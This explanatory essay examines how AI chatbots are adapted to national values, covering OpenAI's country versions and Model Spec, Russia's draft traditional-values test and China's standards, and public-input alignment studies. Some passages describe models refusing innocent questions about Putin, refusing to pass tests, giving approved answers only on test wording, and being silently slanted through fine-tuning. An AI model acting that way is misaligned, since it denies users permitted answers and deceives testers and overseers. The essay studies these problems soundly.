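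The results for 37 countries are much less informative about languages such as Arabic and Spanish, which the 70 per cent rule excluded. In those languages, text from rival governments might balance out, or text from the country that produces the most might dominate. Portuguese passed the rule only because most of its speakers live in Brazil. The test measured how models describe Brazil's government in Portuguese, so it can't show how they describe Angola's, even though Angolans ask questions in the same language.

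Small languages without a state of their own may be the most exposed to the influence of state media on training data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) traced state media through web data that developers use for training and found that it made up 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur text, the highest share the paper highlights. It counts independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as government-controlled outlets, so the figure doesn't measure propaganda. But a few governments' editorial decisions can still affect much of what a model learns in Uyghur and what it tells Uyghurs who have left China.

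## OpenAI's country versions of ChatGPT

Both of those studies found unequal treatment of governments that no company had announced, whereas OpenAI has said publicly that it will adapt ChatGPT to countries and has published rules for doing so. In May 2025 it launched OpenAI for Countries, which offered governments help with data centres and a customised ChatGPT for their citizens, "localized in their language and for their culture" (OpenAI, 2025). The company described this as spreading "democratic AI", which by its definition includes preventing governments from using AI to amass control. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) reported plenty of disagreement about what that phrase means. It also described the amount of customisation as a big open question that matters to countries choosing between American and Chinese systems.

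### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI gave a fuller answer nine months later in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). Some of the document's rules, which OpenAI calls red lines, cover every deployment, including versions for governments. The company won't allow its models to enable severe harms such as violence, persecution or mass surveillance. It also rules out manipulation, "targeted or scaled exclusion", undermining human autonomy and eroding participation in civic processes, and it commits to protecting privacy.

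Other promises cover only products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as ordinary ChatGPT. Users of these products should have easy access to safety-critical information. Localisation may affect language or tone, but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, OpenAI must state in every affected answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it. OpenAI also promises to label anything it adds.

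The Model Spec, the company's public rules for how its models should behave, makes the same division, with one exception. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) wrote that localisation should never override any principle above the lowest level, "except as it relates to legal compliance". The matching sentence in the February policy omits this exception, although the promise of notices implies it. A law that forbids some content can therefore override objectivity even in the consumer product, and the user's remaining protection is the notice. OpenAI revised the Spec on 18 August 2026. The company's *Model Release Notes* list changes about teenagers, false premises and the limits of what models can do, along with some small edits, but none about localisation.

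The Spec also ranks instructions. OpenAI's own rules come first, then instructions from developers (the businesses and institutions that build on its models), then those from users. Below these are guidelines, which a model may set aside based on context alone. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), tone is a guideline, so a model can adjust it without an instruction. Objectivity is a firmer default that only an explicit instruction can change. OpenAI also promises never to intentionally compromise objectivity through its own hidden instructions in products such as ChatGPT.

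### The Emirati version

On the day OpenAI published the policy, Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported for the news site Semafor on a version for the United Arab Emirates. G42 is an AI conglomerate. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the brother of the country's president and also its national security adviser. The parts of the story that matter most for free speech have the weakest sourcing:

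| Claim | Source in the report |
|---|---|
| The version is for use by the country's government | OpenAI officials, whom the report doesn't name |
| It will accommodate the local political outlook and speech restrictions | Unnamed people familiar with the matter |
| The UAE hopes it will project a political line consistent with the monarchy's | One unnamed person who worked on the project |
| It may restrict some content | No source given |
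| The global ChatGPT will remain available, with notices where Emirati law forbids content | Described as OpenAI's plan, with no source given |

The UAE hoped for a political line, but that doesn't show that OpenAI agreed to provide one, and the details were still under discussion. The report also says that OpenAI would fine-tune an existing model because training a new one would cost too much. A hidden instruction to support the monarchy could leak and embarrass the company, but fine-tuning can slant a model's answers without a written instruction, so people could find the slant only by testing the answers.

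OpenAI's work in Abu Dhabi has since grown. The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) reported a series of agreements on 2 November, after the emirate's crown prince met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* lists four agreements, covering government services, energy, investment and education. In the first pilot, AI will help officials check food imports, but the officials will make the final decision. G42 is still involved, through a deal with OpenAI and Abu Dhabi's energy company (Gnana, 2026, *Adnoc signs agreement with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI*).

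A senior official told Essaid (2026), in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, that the partnership began early in the year, around the time Semafor published its story. But a chatbot doesn't need to follow a political line to check food imports, and it is unclear whether the tuned chatbot is part of these agreements or whether anyone is using it.

### The Estonian pilot

OpenAI's example of localisation in the February policy was a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates local curricula and teaching methods. It is part of AI Leap, a national programme in upper secondary schools. The state pays half of the costs and private companies the other half, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*.

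The clearest change is in how the programme's student app responds. The Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app* gives the example of a student who asks about the chemical properties of metals. The app asks what the student already knows, or whether they can think of a reactive metal, instead of giving the answer. Apolitical's *AI Leap* describes two conditions for using the app in schools. Students' conversations may not be used to train the underlying model, and the app must be able to recognise warning signs in a chat and direct the student to Estonian support services.

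Following a curriculum is much less contentious than following a political line, but a curriculum also reflects values. Estonia teaches that the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940, which Russia disputes, and some pupils from Russian-speaking families may hear both accounts. Estonia differs from the Emirati case partly because Estonians can argue about the curriculum in public.

Estonia's AI Leap Foundation commissioned a study of the app's risks from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics, which worked on it from January to June 2026. The centre identified 12 risks, which AI Leap lists publicly. One is that the app may have too little grounding in the Estonian curriculum, language and culture. Another is "value drift", meaning that an app controlled by a foreign provider may convey values that conflict with those of the Estonian state. The centre also warned that an app built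 with Estonia's own skills and infrastructure might be of lower quality and less secure. So Estonia's experts worried about too little adaptation, which is the opposite of the concern about the Emirati version.

OpenAI (2026) reported that ChatGPT Edu, its service for schools and universities, had reached more than 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers in Estonia by May. The next phase was to include further localisation and research with the University of Tartu and Stanford on how AI affects learning. In September, Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026) reported that the programme was expanding to vocational schools.

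Students don't seem to like the app much. Park's *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of a report that OpenAI published in November, gives its average rating as 3.07 out of 5. The app's recommendation score was −27.5, meaning critics well outnumbered enthusiasts. But only 182 people gave a rating, and students may dislike an app because it won't do their homework. OpenAI warns that satisfaction and usage are not evidence of learning. The report has no results on learning yet and doesn't show whether the local adaptation helped.

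### A question about gay rights

Albergotti illustrates the plan for the global product with the example of a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content. A user there who asks about gay rights might get a message that the request violates the country's law. This would be better than the unannounced refusals in the Oversight Board's test, but it would treat a question as an offence, even though a law against promotion may still allow people to ask what the law is.

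OpenAI's written policy describes something less drastic, an answer with a part missing and a label in its place. Suppose a user in such a country asks whether gay couples there should have the same rights as other couples. The model could answer in at least three ways:

| Answer | What it contains | What the user can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The law and its penalties, the main arguments on both sides, and what surveys show about local opinion | Nothing is missing |
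| With a notice | The law, its penalties and the government's reasons, plus a note that the ban prevents the model from giving arguments for equal rights | What kind of material to look for elsewhere |
| Silent change of emphasis | Everything in the full answer, but with three paragraphs on tradition and public opposition and half a sentence on the case for equal rights | Nothing, unless they can compare it with another version |

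The full answer serves the user best, but it may be illegal if a court counts any argument for equal rights as promotion. A company that gives it may then have to leave the country or pay fines.

An answer with a notice is still one-sided, because the user learns that there are arguments for equal rights but not what they are or whether they are any good. This changes the balance of facts, which the Spec allows only under its exception for legal compliance. The notice helps people who can look elsewhere. How much it has to cover depends on how broadly OpenAI interprets the ban, and the February policy doesn't address what the company would do if a government banned the notices too.

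The same law could also conflict with OpenAI's promise about safety-critical information, for example when a gay teenager asks how to respond to blackmail or avoid HIV. The Spec includes the legal exception only in its principle on localisation, so on a literal reading this information should stay available regardless of local law. A government might still interpret its law as prohibiting it.

The silent change of emphasis is the worst of the three because the user has no reason to look further. OpenAI's policy forbids it in the consumer product, where localisation mustn't alter the balance of facts. But OpenAI promises notices only for what it removes or adds, and a change of emphasis involves neither. The slant could even arise by accident, from local training text. Outsiders could look for it with blind comparisons between countries, like those Waight and colleagues made between languages.

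### When a government is the customer

As written, OpenAI's consumer promises don't cover a version that a government provides to its staff. OpenAI encourages developers and the administrators of organisations' accounts to follow the same principles, but doesn't require them to. ChatGPT Edu also seems to be a product for organisations. If so, Estonian students have no firmer written guarantee from OpenAI than Emirati officials do, and the students rely on their ministry and schools instead.

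The ranking of instructions widens this gap, because objectivity is a default that a developer can override with an explicit instruction. OpenAI argues that an explicit instruction keeps such a change "transparent and legible". That is true for whoever writes the instruction, but if a ministry writes it, the people reading the answers may never see it. The Spec acknowledges that users may not be aware of developers' messages.

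How much this matters depends on who uses the chatbot. An official who drafts letters for the government already knows the official position and probably has to follow it. But if a ministry puts the same system on a public website, residents may get the monarchy's position while believing they are using ordinary ChatGPT. "For use by the country's government" could describe either use, and in 2025 OpenAI originally planned to provide customised versions to citizens.

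The red lines still apply to both uses. A chatbot that told residents a lawful petition was illegal would seem to erode participation in civic processes, but one that only declined to criticise the royal family probably wouldn't. Many cases are harder to judge, such as an account of the ruling family that leaves out its critics, and the red lines don't specify how much slant counts as manipulation. OpenAI also interprets these rules itself, whereas in some countries the state certifies models.

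OpenAI's fallback is that anyone can use its consumer product, where the stronger promises apply. The reported plan to keep the global ChatGPT available in the UAE makes this a real protection there. But people will compare the official version with the global one only if they already suspect it, and a clerk may have to use the official version at work. OpenAI could fix much of this problem by requiring notices in every version the public can use.

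### Tone and substance on moral questions

A model can often change its tone without changing the substance of its answer, for example by addressing an older person formally or replying in Emirati dialect. But some changes of substance are clearly right. The Estonian app should refer a distressed student to services in Estonia, and a tenant in Dubai needs to know Emirati law. OpenAI's rule therefore makes sense only if it means that a model shouldn't give people in different countries different accounts of the same matter.

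The distinction between tone and facts is harder to apply when the wording carries a moral judgement. "The law protects children from homosexual propaganda" and "the law punishes people for speaking up for gay rights" could describe the same statute. If OpenAI classes that choice as tone, a country's version could take a side without changing any facts.

The answers to some questions, such as whether it is wrong for two men to live as a couple, also depend mostly on values rather than facts. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) gives the default for such subjects as helping users explore several perspectives, so the model should explain why people disagree. But the February policy states that locally relevant AI has to reflect "cultural norms and values". It is difficult to see how a model could do that on a moral question while changing only its language and tone. Either local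 values will affect what some answers recommend, or OpenAI is offering governments less than it seems to be.

One check would be to show two countries' versions of an answer to local people who disagree about the issue and ask them which side the writer is on. If they consistently see a difference, the versions differ in more than tone.

### Why OpenAI adapts its models, and the objections

OpenAI's main reason for making country versions of ChatGPT is that few countries can build the most capable models themselves, and governments have asked it for more than a translation. It also doesn't want to settle moral questions for everyone because, it writes, there is often "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". If it trained models to obey only the instructions that fit its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality on a very broad scale.

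This is a good argument for letting users choose, but it doesn't explain why a government should choose for them. An Emirati who disagrees with the monarchy deserves a fair account of the arguments as much as an American who disagrees with OpenAI does. The company's promise of a democratic alternative to authoritarian AI would also mean less if one of its products followed a monarchy's political line.

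OpenAI's fundraising gives critics another reason for doubt. MGX, a G42-backed investment vehicle, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and Altman was seeking another $50 billion when Semafor published its report. OpenAI has to enforce its limits against a partner whose money it may want, though none of this shows that investors influenced the policy.

Refusing to adapt anything wouldn't be neutral either. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* argues that AI models are cultural as well as technical. The Estonian worry about value drift is also about this cultural side.

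Albergotti expects governments to find AI harder to control than social media, because models are unpredictable, users can trick them into ignoring restrictions, and dissidents could distribute their own fine-tuned versions of open models that run on a phone. He is probably right about people determined to get round the restrictions, but most people will use whatever chatbot their school, employer or government gives them. For companies that censor, he thinks the immediate risk is bad press.

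## State tests for national values in Russia and China

OpenAI wrote its own limits on localisation and interprets them itself. In Russia and China, the state defines the values that a model's answers must fit and sets tests for them. China's rules already cover the chatbots that companies offer to the public there. Russia's test is still a draft that would take effect on 1 March 2027 and bind only developers who want an official status for their model.

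### Russia's sovereign and national models

President Vladimir Putin signed Russia's first law on large AI models on 26 July 2026. *Russia’s AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) describes a much broader draft from March, which also covered individuals' rights and the duties of companies that use AI. Lawyers, businesses and even organisations linked to the government criticised it heavily, and a narrower bill replaced it in June. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed that bill in all three readings within two days, according to CNews' *Как в России будут регулировать искусственный интеллект для поддержки духовно-нравственных ценностей* (2026).

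The law covers general-purpose models with at least 1 billion parameters, including some small enough to run on a laptop. It creates two kinds of approved model, "sovereign" and "national". The law firm Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) describes the requirements they share. The Russian state, a regional or local authority, or a Russian citizen with no other nationality must hold more than half the votes in the company that develops the model. The model must produce its answers in Russian-owned data centres in Russia. It also needs official confirmation that it complies with Russian law and with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

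| Requirement | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Russian control | Over every stage of development | Over essential characteristics, such as the model's structure |
| Foreign components | Not allowed | Allowed under an open-source licence |
| Repeating the whole development process | The developer must make this possible | Not required |

Developers may train either kind on foreign data, according to *Новые законы в России* ("New Laws in Russia"; Girich, Ermokhin and colleagues, 2026), a review by the Gaidar Institute, an economic research centre in Moscow.

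The national category suits Russian companies because many of them build on Chinese models. Kuteynikov and Popovets report that Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro using the weights of Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and that T-Bank and MTS also build on Qwen. Sber, the state-controlled bank, trains GigaChat from scratch, but its engineers say they modelled the design on DeepSeek's.

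Developers who obtain either status get preferential treatment in state purchasing, access to data from government systems and priority in some sectors, starting with education and public services, according to Antipov's *Российским ИИ-моделям придется пройти тест на традиционные ценности ради господдержки* (2026). The law also lets them train on copyrighted works that they obtained lawfully or that are freely accessible. The government may also require state bodies and other sensitive sectors to use only sovereign and national models, according to Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026). Existing systems are exempt until September 2032 if their data stay in Russia.

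A company that doesn't want the status can skip the test and still offer its chatbot to Russians. But the developer makes that choice, not the user. If schools may use only approved models, pupils will get one whether or not their families share the values in the test.

### The legal list of values

The law doesn't list the values. Officials told the newspaper Vedomosti that they see no need for a new list, Antipov reports, because Presidential Decree 809 already contains one. Putin signed that decree in November 2022. It names:

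- life, dignity, and human rights and freedoms
- patriotism, civic-mindedness, and service to the Fatherland and responsibility for its fate
- high moral ideals, a strong family and creative labour
- the priority of the spiritual over the material
- humanism, mercy, justice and collectivism
- mutual help and mutual respect
- historical memory and the continuity of generations
- the unity of Russia's peoples

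Hardly anyone objects to mercy or justice, and an American or Chinese list of values might include both. Disagreements begin when two of the values conflict, as freedom and collectivism often do, and the decree gives little guidance on which should prevail. It is more specific about threats to the values, which it says include the promotion of "non-traditional sexual relations". It credits Islam, Buddhism, Judaism and other religions with shaping the values, but gives Orthodox Christianity a special role.

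Antipov describes turning ideas such as justice and historical memory into measurable criteria as the main unsolved problem.

### How the draft test would work

On 30 November 2026, the independent Russian broadcaster TV Rain reported in *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026) that the Ministry of Digital Development had posted draft rules on the government's website for checking AI models' compliance with traditional values.

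A developer seeking either status would first disclose the model's architecture and number of parameters and prove that its servers are in Russia. It would also give the testers unlimited access to the model's programming interface, so that their software could send questions automatically. This allows far more thorough testing than typing questions into a chat window.

The Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, would run the test, and the federal budget would pay for it. Under an earlier plan, which officials were discussing in August, developers would have tested their own models first, and any of several accredited laboratories would have checked the results and tried to trick the model into breaking its internal rules. The ministry would have made the final decision. A single institute should be more consistent than several competing laboratories,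 but a developer that disagrees with its judgement would have no other laboratory to go to.

The institute would give the model test tasks and compare its answers with reference data, partly using other AI models as graders. A grading model typically receives the question, the answer and an approved answer, and judges whether the two answers agree. It can grade thousands of answers cheaply, but its mistakes affect the result. Suppose 95 per cent of a model's answers are acceptable and the grader misjudges one answer in ten, in either direction. The measured pass rate is then 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86 per cent. If the pass mark were 90 per cent, the model would fail despite having enough acceptable answers to pass.

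The test tasks would be published and updated at most once a year. Publication is a safeguard because Russians could see what the state is asking and object to it, but it also lets developers train a model on the exact questions. A model trained this way could give the approved answer in the test and a different one when a user rewords the question, since small changes of format can considerably shift a model's stated values. Experts interviewed by Vedomosti in August wanted rules on reproducing results and on retesting a model after each update.

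TV Rain's report doesn't mention a pass mark or explain how the institute would score a refusal. The scoring of refusals could matter a great deal, because if a refusal can't fail the test, the easiest way for a model to pass is to refuse to answer. Anna Ryzhova of the University of Passau, who studies how language models are adapted to Russian propaganda, says in Meduza's *Ethics abroad, control at home* (2026) that GigaChat and Yandex's Alice AI refuse to answer even innocent questions about Putin.

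### How a contested value becomes a right answer

Suppose the test includes this invented question: "My wife and I have decided not to have children. Our parents call us selfish. Are they right?" To grade the answers automatically, somebody has to write a reference answer. Suppose they write that a strong family with children is a traditional Russian value, and that the parents are right to care about the continuity of generations.

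| Model's answer | Values in the decree that support it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Your parents are right, and you should reconsider | Strong family, continuity of generations | Pass |
| Russians disagree about this; here are your parents' reasons and those of couples like you | Mutual respect | Uncertain |
| No, this is your decision, and the two of you are a family | Dignity, human rights and freedoms | Fail |

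The decree supports all three answers. Before any model takes the test, the author of the reference answer chooses which values to apply, and this choice is the contested step. The grader then measures only how closely each answer matches the reference, and the result looks like a technical score.

Couples who have chosen not to have children would fail this question, as would a mother of five who considers the matter private. A nun might also fail, although she could defend her childlessness with another item on the list, the priority of the spiritual over the material. The third answer could also fail the other half of the assessment, on compliance with the law, because Russia banned the promotion of childlessness in 2024.

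Patriotism raises the same difficulty with more at stake. A test could include the question of whether someone can love Russia and oppose a war it is fighting. The values of life, humanism and mercy support a yes, while service to the Fatherland could support a no. Russians have gone to prison for criticising the war in Ukraine, so the reference answer seems very unlikely to be an unqualified yes. Opponents of the war who consider themselves patriots would then hold a view that an approved model treats as wrong.

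Models fine-tuned on survey answers also lost minority views, but the surveys had recorded those views, which a reference answer doesn't have to do. The institute could write better reference answers, for instance by requiring a model to explain both the parents' view and the couple's. The draft, as TV Rain describes it, doesn't rule this out, so the reference data will probably matter more than the rest of the procedure. The ministry worked on its rules with specialists from the IT industry, according to Vedomosti's *Минцифры разработало правила для развития ИИ* (2026). Meduza reports that Russian civil society has no part in the process.

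### China's content duties and testing standard

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China, whether or not the developer wants an official status. Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold the "core socialist values". It also prohibits content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity, and requires providers to take steps to prevent discrimination.

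The Communist Party's official list has 12 core socialist values, including democracy, freedom, equality, patriotism and friendliness. A national standard for AI, GB/T 45654-2025, has applied since November 2025 and builds on TC260-003, a document that a standards committee issued in February 2024. TC260-003 names 31 risks. It lists eight of them as violations of core socialist values, but these are mostly the prohibitions in Article 4, such as inciting separatism or spreading harmful falsehoods. A model can therefore fail for criticising the political system, but it can't fail for saying too little about values such as freedom.

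The 2024 document requires three sets of questions:

| Questions | Minimum number | Minimum sample per test | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| That the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| That the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Providers write the questions themselves. They may carry out the assessment or hire another organisation to do it, and they submit the results when they register the service with the authorities.

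A model may refuse no more than 15 of a sample of 300 questions that it should answer. These cover subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, so a model that avoids everything sensitive will fail. The limit makes the chatbot more useful, because a student can ask about the constitution and get a reply. But the reply also has to be acceptable under the first set of questions, which encourages developers to train models to give the official account.

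China's test mainly penalises forbidden content, so a model can often pass on a question like the couple's by staying neutral. Russia's draft compares answers with reference data, so a neutral answer may fail if the reference favours one side. In that respect, the Russian test could be stricter than the Chinese one.

### The argument from foreign influence

Putin argued for Russia's policy at Sber's AI Journey conference on 26 November 2026. He argued that a model trained on foreign values suggests them to millions of people without their noticing and shapes how they think. Kommersant's *Путин призвал обучать ИИ-модели на отечественных ценностях* (2026) reports that he called for Russia to preserve its identity and prove the advantages of its own values. He asked government bodies and scientific and cultural institutions to digitise more material for training, and described the issue as sovereignty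 over "our thinking" as well as technological independence.

Putin also presented the policy as a matter of choice. *Путин обвинил иностранный ИИ в навязывании россиянам «нетрадиционных» ценностей* (2026), published by the Belarusian opposition site Charter 97, quotes him as saying that people should be able to choose among AI models, including Russian ones, on a new device instead of finding a single foreign app preinstalled.

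China's government makes a similar argument about sovereignty. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' internal affairs and social systems.

This argument is partly right. Leading models lean towards Western values when nobody tells them about the user, and few Russians had any say in that. Companies also seldom publish their guidelines for raters, whereas under Russia's draft the test tasks would at least be published.

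But a foreign lean is a reason to train models on more Russian books and archives, and to offer people more models. It doesn't show that Russians share the government's values. Decree 809 is an official's list, so it doesn't measure public opinion, and Russians who reject parts of it didn't necessarily get their views from abroad. Meduza reports that at a congress of political consultants on 2 December, the Kremlin official Boris Rapoport said the state needs to build its preferred ideology into AI quickly, and estimated that more than half of Russians who use AI rely on foreign models. That sounds like a plan to change what people think as much as to protect it. The promise of choice is also hard to reconcile with Ryzhova's account of how the state has made ChatGPT harder to reach without banning it.

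The reliance on Qwen weakens the argument further. If a model passes on its developers' values unnoticed, a national model built on Qwen may pass on values from China, where developers must satisfy their own government's rules. A test with published questions would catch only the differences its authors thought to ask about.

Some critics reject the law altogether. Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026) argues that the law puts domestic models under state control and that Moscow now wants to export the same approach. The Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence* calls Russian AI an instrument for imposing state ideology. These critics may be right about the aim, but no model has taken the test yet, so they can't point to its effects.

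The Gaidar Institute's objection is narrower and harder to answer. Girich and colleagues warned in July that without defined criteria, developers can't know in advance whether a model complies, and that officials with wide discretion may abuse it, for example by taking bribes. The November draft partly addresses this because it names the institute and says the tasks will be published, but developers still can't predict the result if the reference answers stay secret or depend on one reading of "justice".

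### Ethnic, religious and sexual minorities

The law's provisions on sovereign and national models take effect on 1 March 2027, so no certified Russian model exists for researchers to test. The legal half of the assessment gives some idea of what to expect. Russia's Supreme Court banned the Jehovah's Witnesses' organisation in 2017 and, in 2023, banned what it called the international LGBT movement as extremist. A model that told a gay teenager that nothing was wrong with him might be judged to break the law as well as the decree, so the safest course for a developer would be to have the model say nothing on the subject.

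The decree mentions ethnic minorities only under the unity of Russia's peoples, a value that may count against their own accounts of history. Some Tatars hold a day of mourning each October for the defenders of Kazan, which Ivan the Terrible captured in 1552. An answer that calls this a conquest reflects their historical memory, which is also on the decree's list of values. But a reference answer about unity might describe Kazan as joining Russia.

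China's rules offer minorities some explicit protection. Nine of the 31 risks in the 2024 document concern discrimination, including by ethnicity, belief and sex, but none mentions sexual orientation. The overall pass mark also weakens this protection. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concerned ethnic discrimination, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A model could fail all 25 and still score 97.5 per cent by passing the rest.

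A test for discriminatory statements also doesn't detect what a model leaves out. The United Nations human rights office concluded in 2022 that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity. A description of Xinjiang that praised Uyghur music and food but omitted the detentions would contain no insult to Uyghurs. One that mentioned the detentions might be counted as harming the country's image and so score lower.

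Researchers could measure the effect of Russia's test by asking three models the same questions about Tatars, Jehovah's Witnesses and gay people: the original Qwen, a Russian model built on it before March 2027, and the certified version. The difference between the first two would show what the Russian company had changed on its own. A further change in the certified version would be evidence of the test's influence, especially if it appeared only on subjects that the published tasks cover.

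## Asking the public and communities to set the norms

In Russia and China, officials decide which values a model's answers must fit. Several research projects have instead asked members of the public how a model should behave. The argument for this is practical as well as democratic, since Bagheri Nezhad finds that tests cover different stereotypes and harms when communities help design them. But any such project must decide whom to ask, what to do when 30 per cent of them disagree, who can refuse to take part, and who can change the result later.

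### Ratings from 1,500 people

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains conversations between people and 21 language models, along with a profile of each person. The researchers recruited 1,500 people in late 2023 and asked each for six conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to them and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good.

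The 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38, but 48 per cent lived in the United States or Britain. The researchers recruited fluent English speakers through Prolific, a website for paid studies, though 49 participants rated their English as only intermediate or basic. Every eligible Prolific worker in Africa lived in South Africa. Nobody in the dataset lived in India, China, Nigeria or Brazil. Of the 50 participants born in the Middle East, 47 came from Israel. Only 31 of the 1,500 participants described themselves as Muslim.

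Participants didn't even agree on whether a model should reflect their values. On average, they rated the importance of this at 54 out of 100, with answers spread widely on both sides.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated a small group picking one model for everybody. When 100 white Americans chose, the average rating across the whole American sample tended to be higher than when a representative 100 chose, but non-white people were worse off. A developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the unrepresentative group. No model satisfied a majority. The most popular one in the American sample had a 45 per cent chance of beating three randomly chosen rivals, compared with 25 per cent if people had picked at random.

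### A reward model for each country

Developers can use such ratings to train a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers to guide its training. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer answer A and 30 per cent prefer answer B. In the usual method, the probability that someone prefers A is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*A* − *B*)), where *A* and *B* are the two scores. This equals 0.7 when A scores 0.85 points more than B. The reward model records the disagreement as a small gap in scores, but a chatbot trained to get the highest score will tend to write answers like A for everyone.

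*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) trains separate reward models for seven countries in PRISM: Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. It compares each participant's choice with the scores of a general reward model, which stands in for mainstream opinion. It does this instead of giving small countries extra weight.

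Their method first removes choices that the general model already agrees with, because these reveal little about the country. It then gives each remaining choice a weight:

*W* = min(e^((*a* − *b*)/*β*), 1)

Here *a* is the general model's score for the answer the participant preferred, *b* is its score for the rejected answer, and *β* controls how sharply the weight falls. For example, a Canadian who asked whether Nietzsche was wrong preferred an answer that declined to judge. The general model scored that answer −0.89 and the other 0.51. With *β* set to 1, the weight is e^−1.4, or 0.25, so this choice counts a quarter as much as one where the general model scores both answers equally.

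Oh and colleagues assume that a choice strongly at odds with the general model is more likely to be an error or an extreme view. Some of their examples support this, such as a preferred answer about slicing a cheesecake that ended in stray computer code. But the formula can't distinguish a mistake from a deeply held local view that the general model scores badly, so it gives less weight to more distinctive views.

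The method also treats dissent within a country oddly, because whether it keeps the dissenters' choices depends on which option the general model scores higher. Suppose 70 Chileans prefer A, 30 prefer B, and the general model scores A two points higher. The filter removes all 70 choices for A and keeps the 30 for B, each with a weight of 0.14. If the general model scores B two points higher instead, the filter removes the 30 and keeps the 70.

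The gains were modest. Oh and colleagues measured how often a reward model gave the higher score to the answer a participant had preferred. With the older OpenAssistant model, ordinary training on each country's ratings raised the average from 58.6 to 62.1 per cent, and the best version of the new method raised it to 63.4. With the larger Tülu 3, the corresponding figures were 62.6, 62.9 and 63.0. The biggest gain over ordinary training was nearly 7 points, for Mexico, but the test there used ratings from only about ten people.

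On a separate set of survey questions, the average similarity between the reward models' scores and people's answers rose from 83.0 to 89.7 out of 100. That average covers only four countries, and the researchers left out New Zealand and Israel because ordinary training had done better there in the earlier test.

Oh and colleagues warn that countries are "not monolithic" and that national averages can hide minority views. They add that models trained on English ratings may not reflect what people in Chile or Mexico prefer in Spanish. These warnings matter more than the small gains, because a company could easily market such a reward model as "Mexican values".

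### Americans voting on a chatbot's rules

Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, uses a written set of principles called a "constitution", whereas people who rate answers don't have to say what principle they are applying. During training, an AI compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to supply the principles. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and geography, but it didn't take race into account because the survey company's tools couldn't. It also excluded people who hadn't read about or discussed generative AI.

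Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how an AI should behave, and could add their own after 30 votes. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants added 1,127 more. The researchers then cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything that this kind of training couldn't achieve, such as making the AI report crimes.

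Software sorted the voters into two groups by how they had voted. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. The researchers set the cut-off at 0.723 so that the new constitution would have 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's existing one.

This rule is strict. If 70 per cent of each group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, and fails. If both groups agree at the same rate, that rate must be at least 85 per cent for the statement to pass. Given that one group was nearly twice as large as the other, a statement that 30 per cent of all voters don't support fails however those voters are split between the groups.

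The dissenters could block a rule without being able to decide what the model did instead. One rejected statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. The constitution includes neither, so the model's other principles and its earlier training determine how it handles such conflicts. Cultures often differ most on these questions, as when a woman's parents oppose her marriage.

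*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. That is too simple when 30 per cent of people dissent, but it is right about small minorities. If 30 people in a group of 350 reject a statement that everyone else supports, the statement scores 0.91 and easily passes. A religious minority of 3 per cent of the country could therefore lose every vote.

### How the public constitution changed the model

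Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The public model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of BBQ, the American test of bias, and the difference was especially large for disability. The public constitution included a principle about disabled people that Anthropic's lacked.

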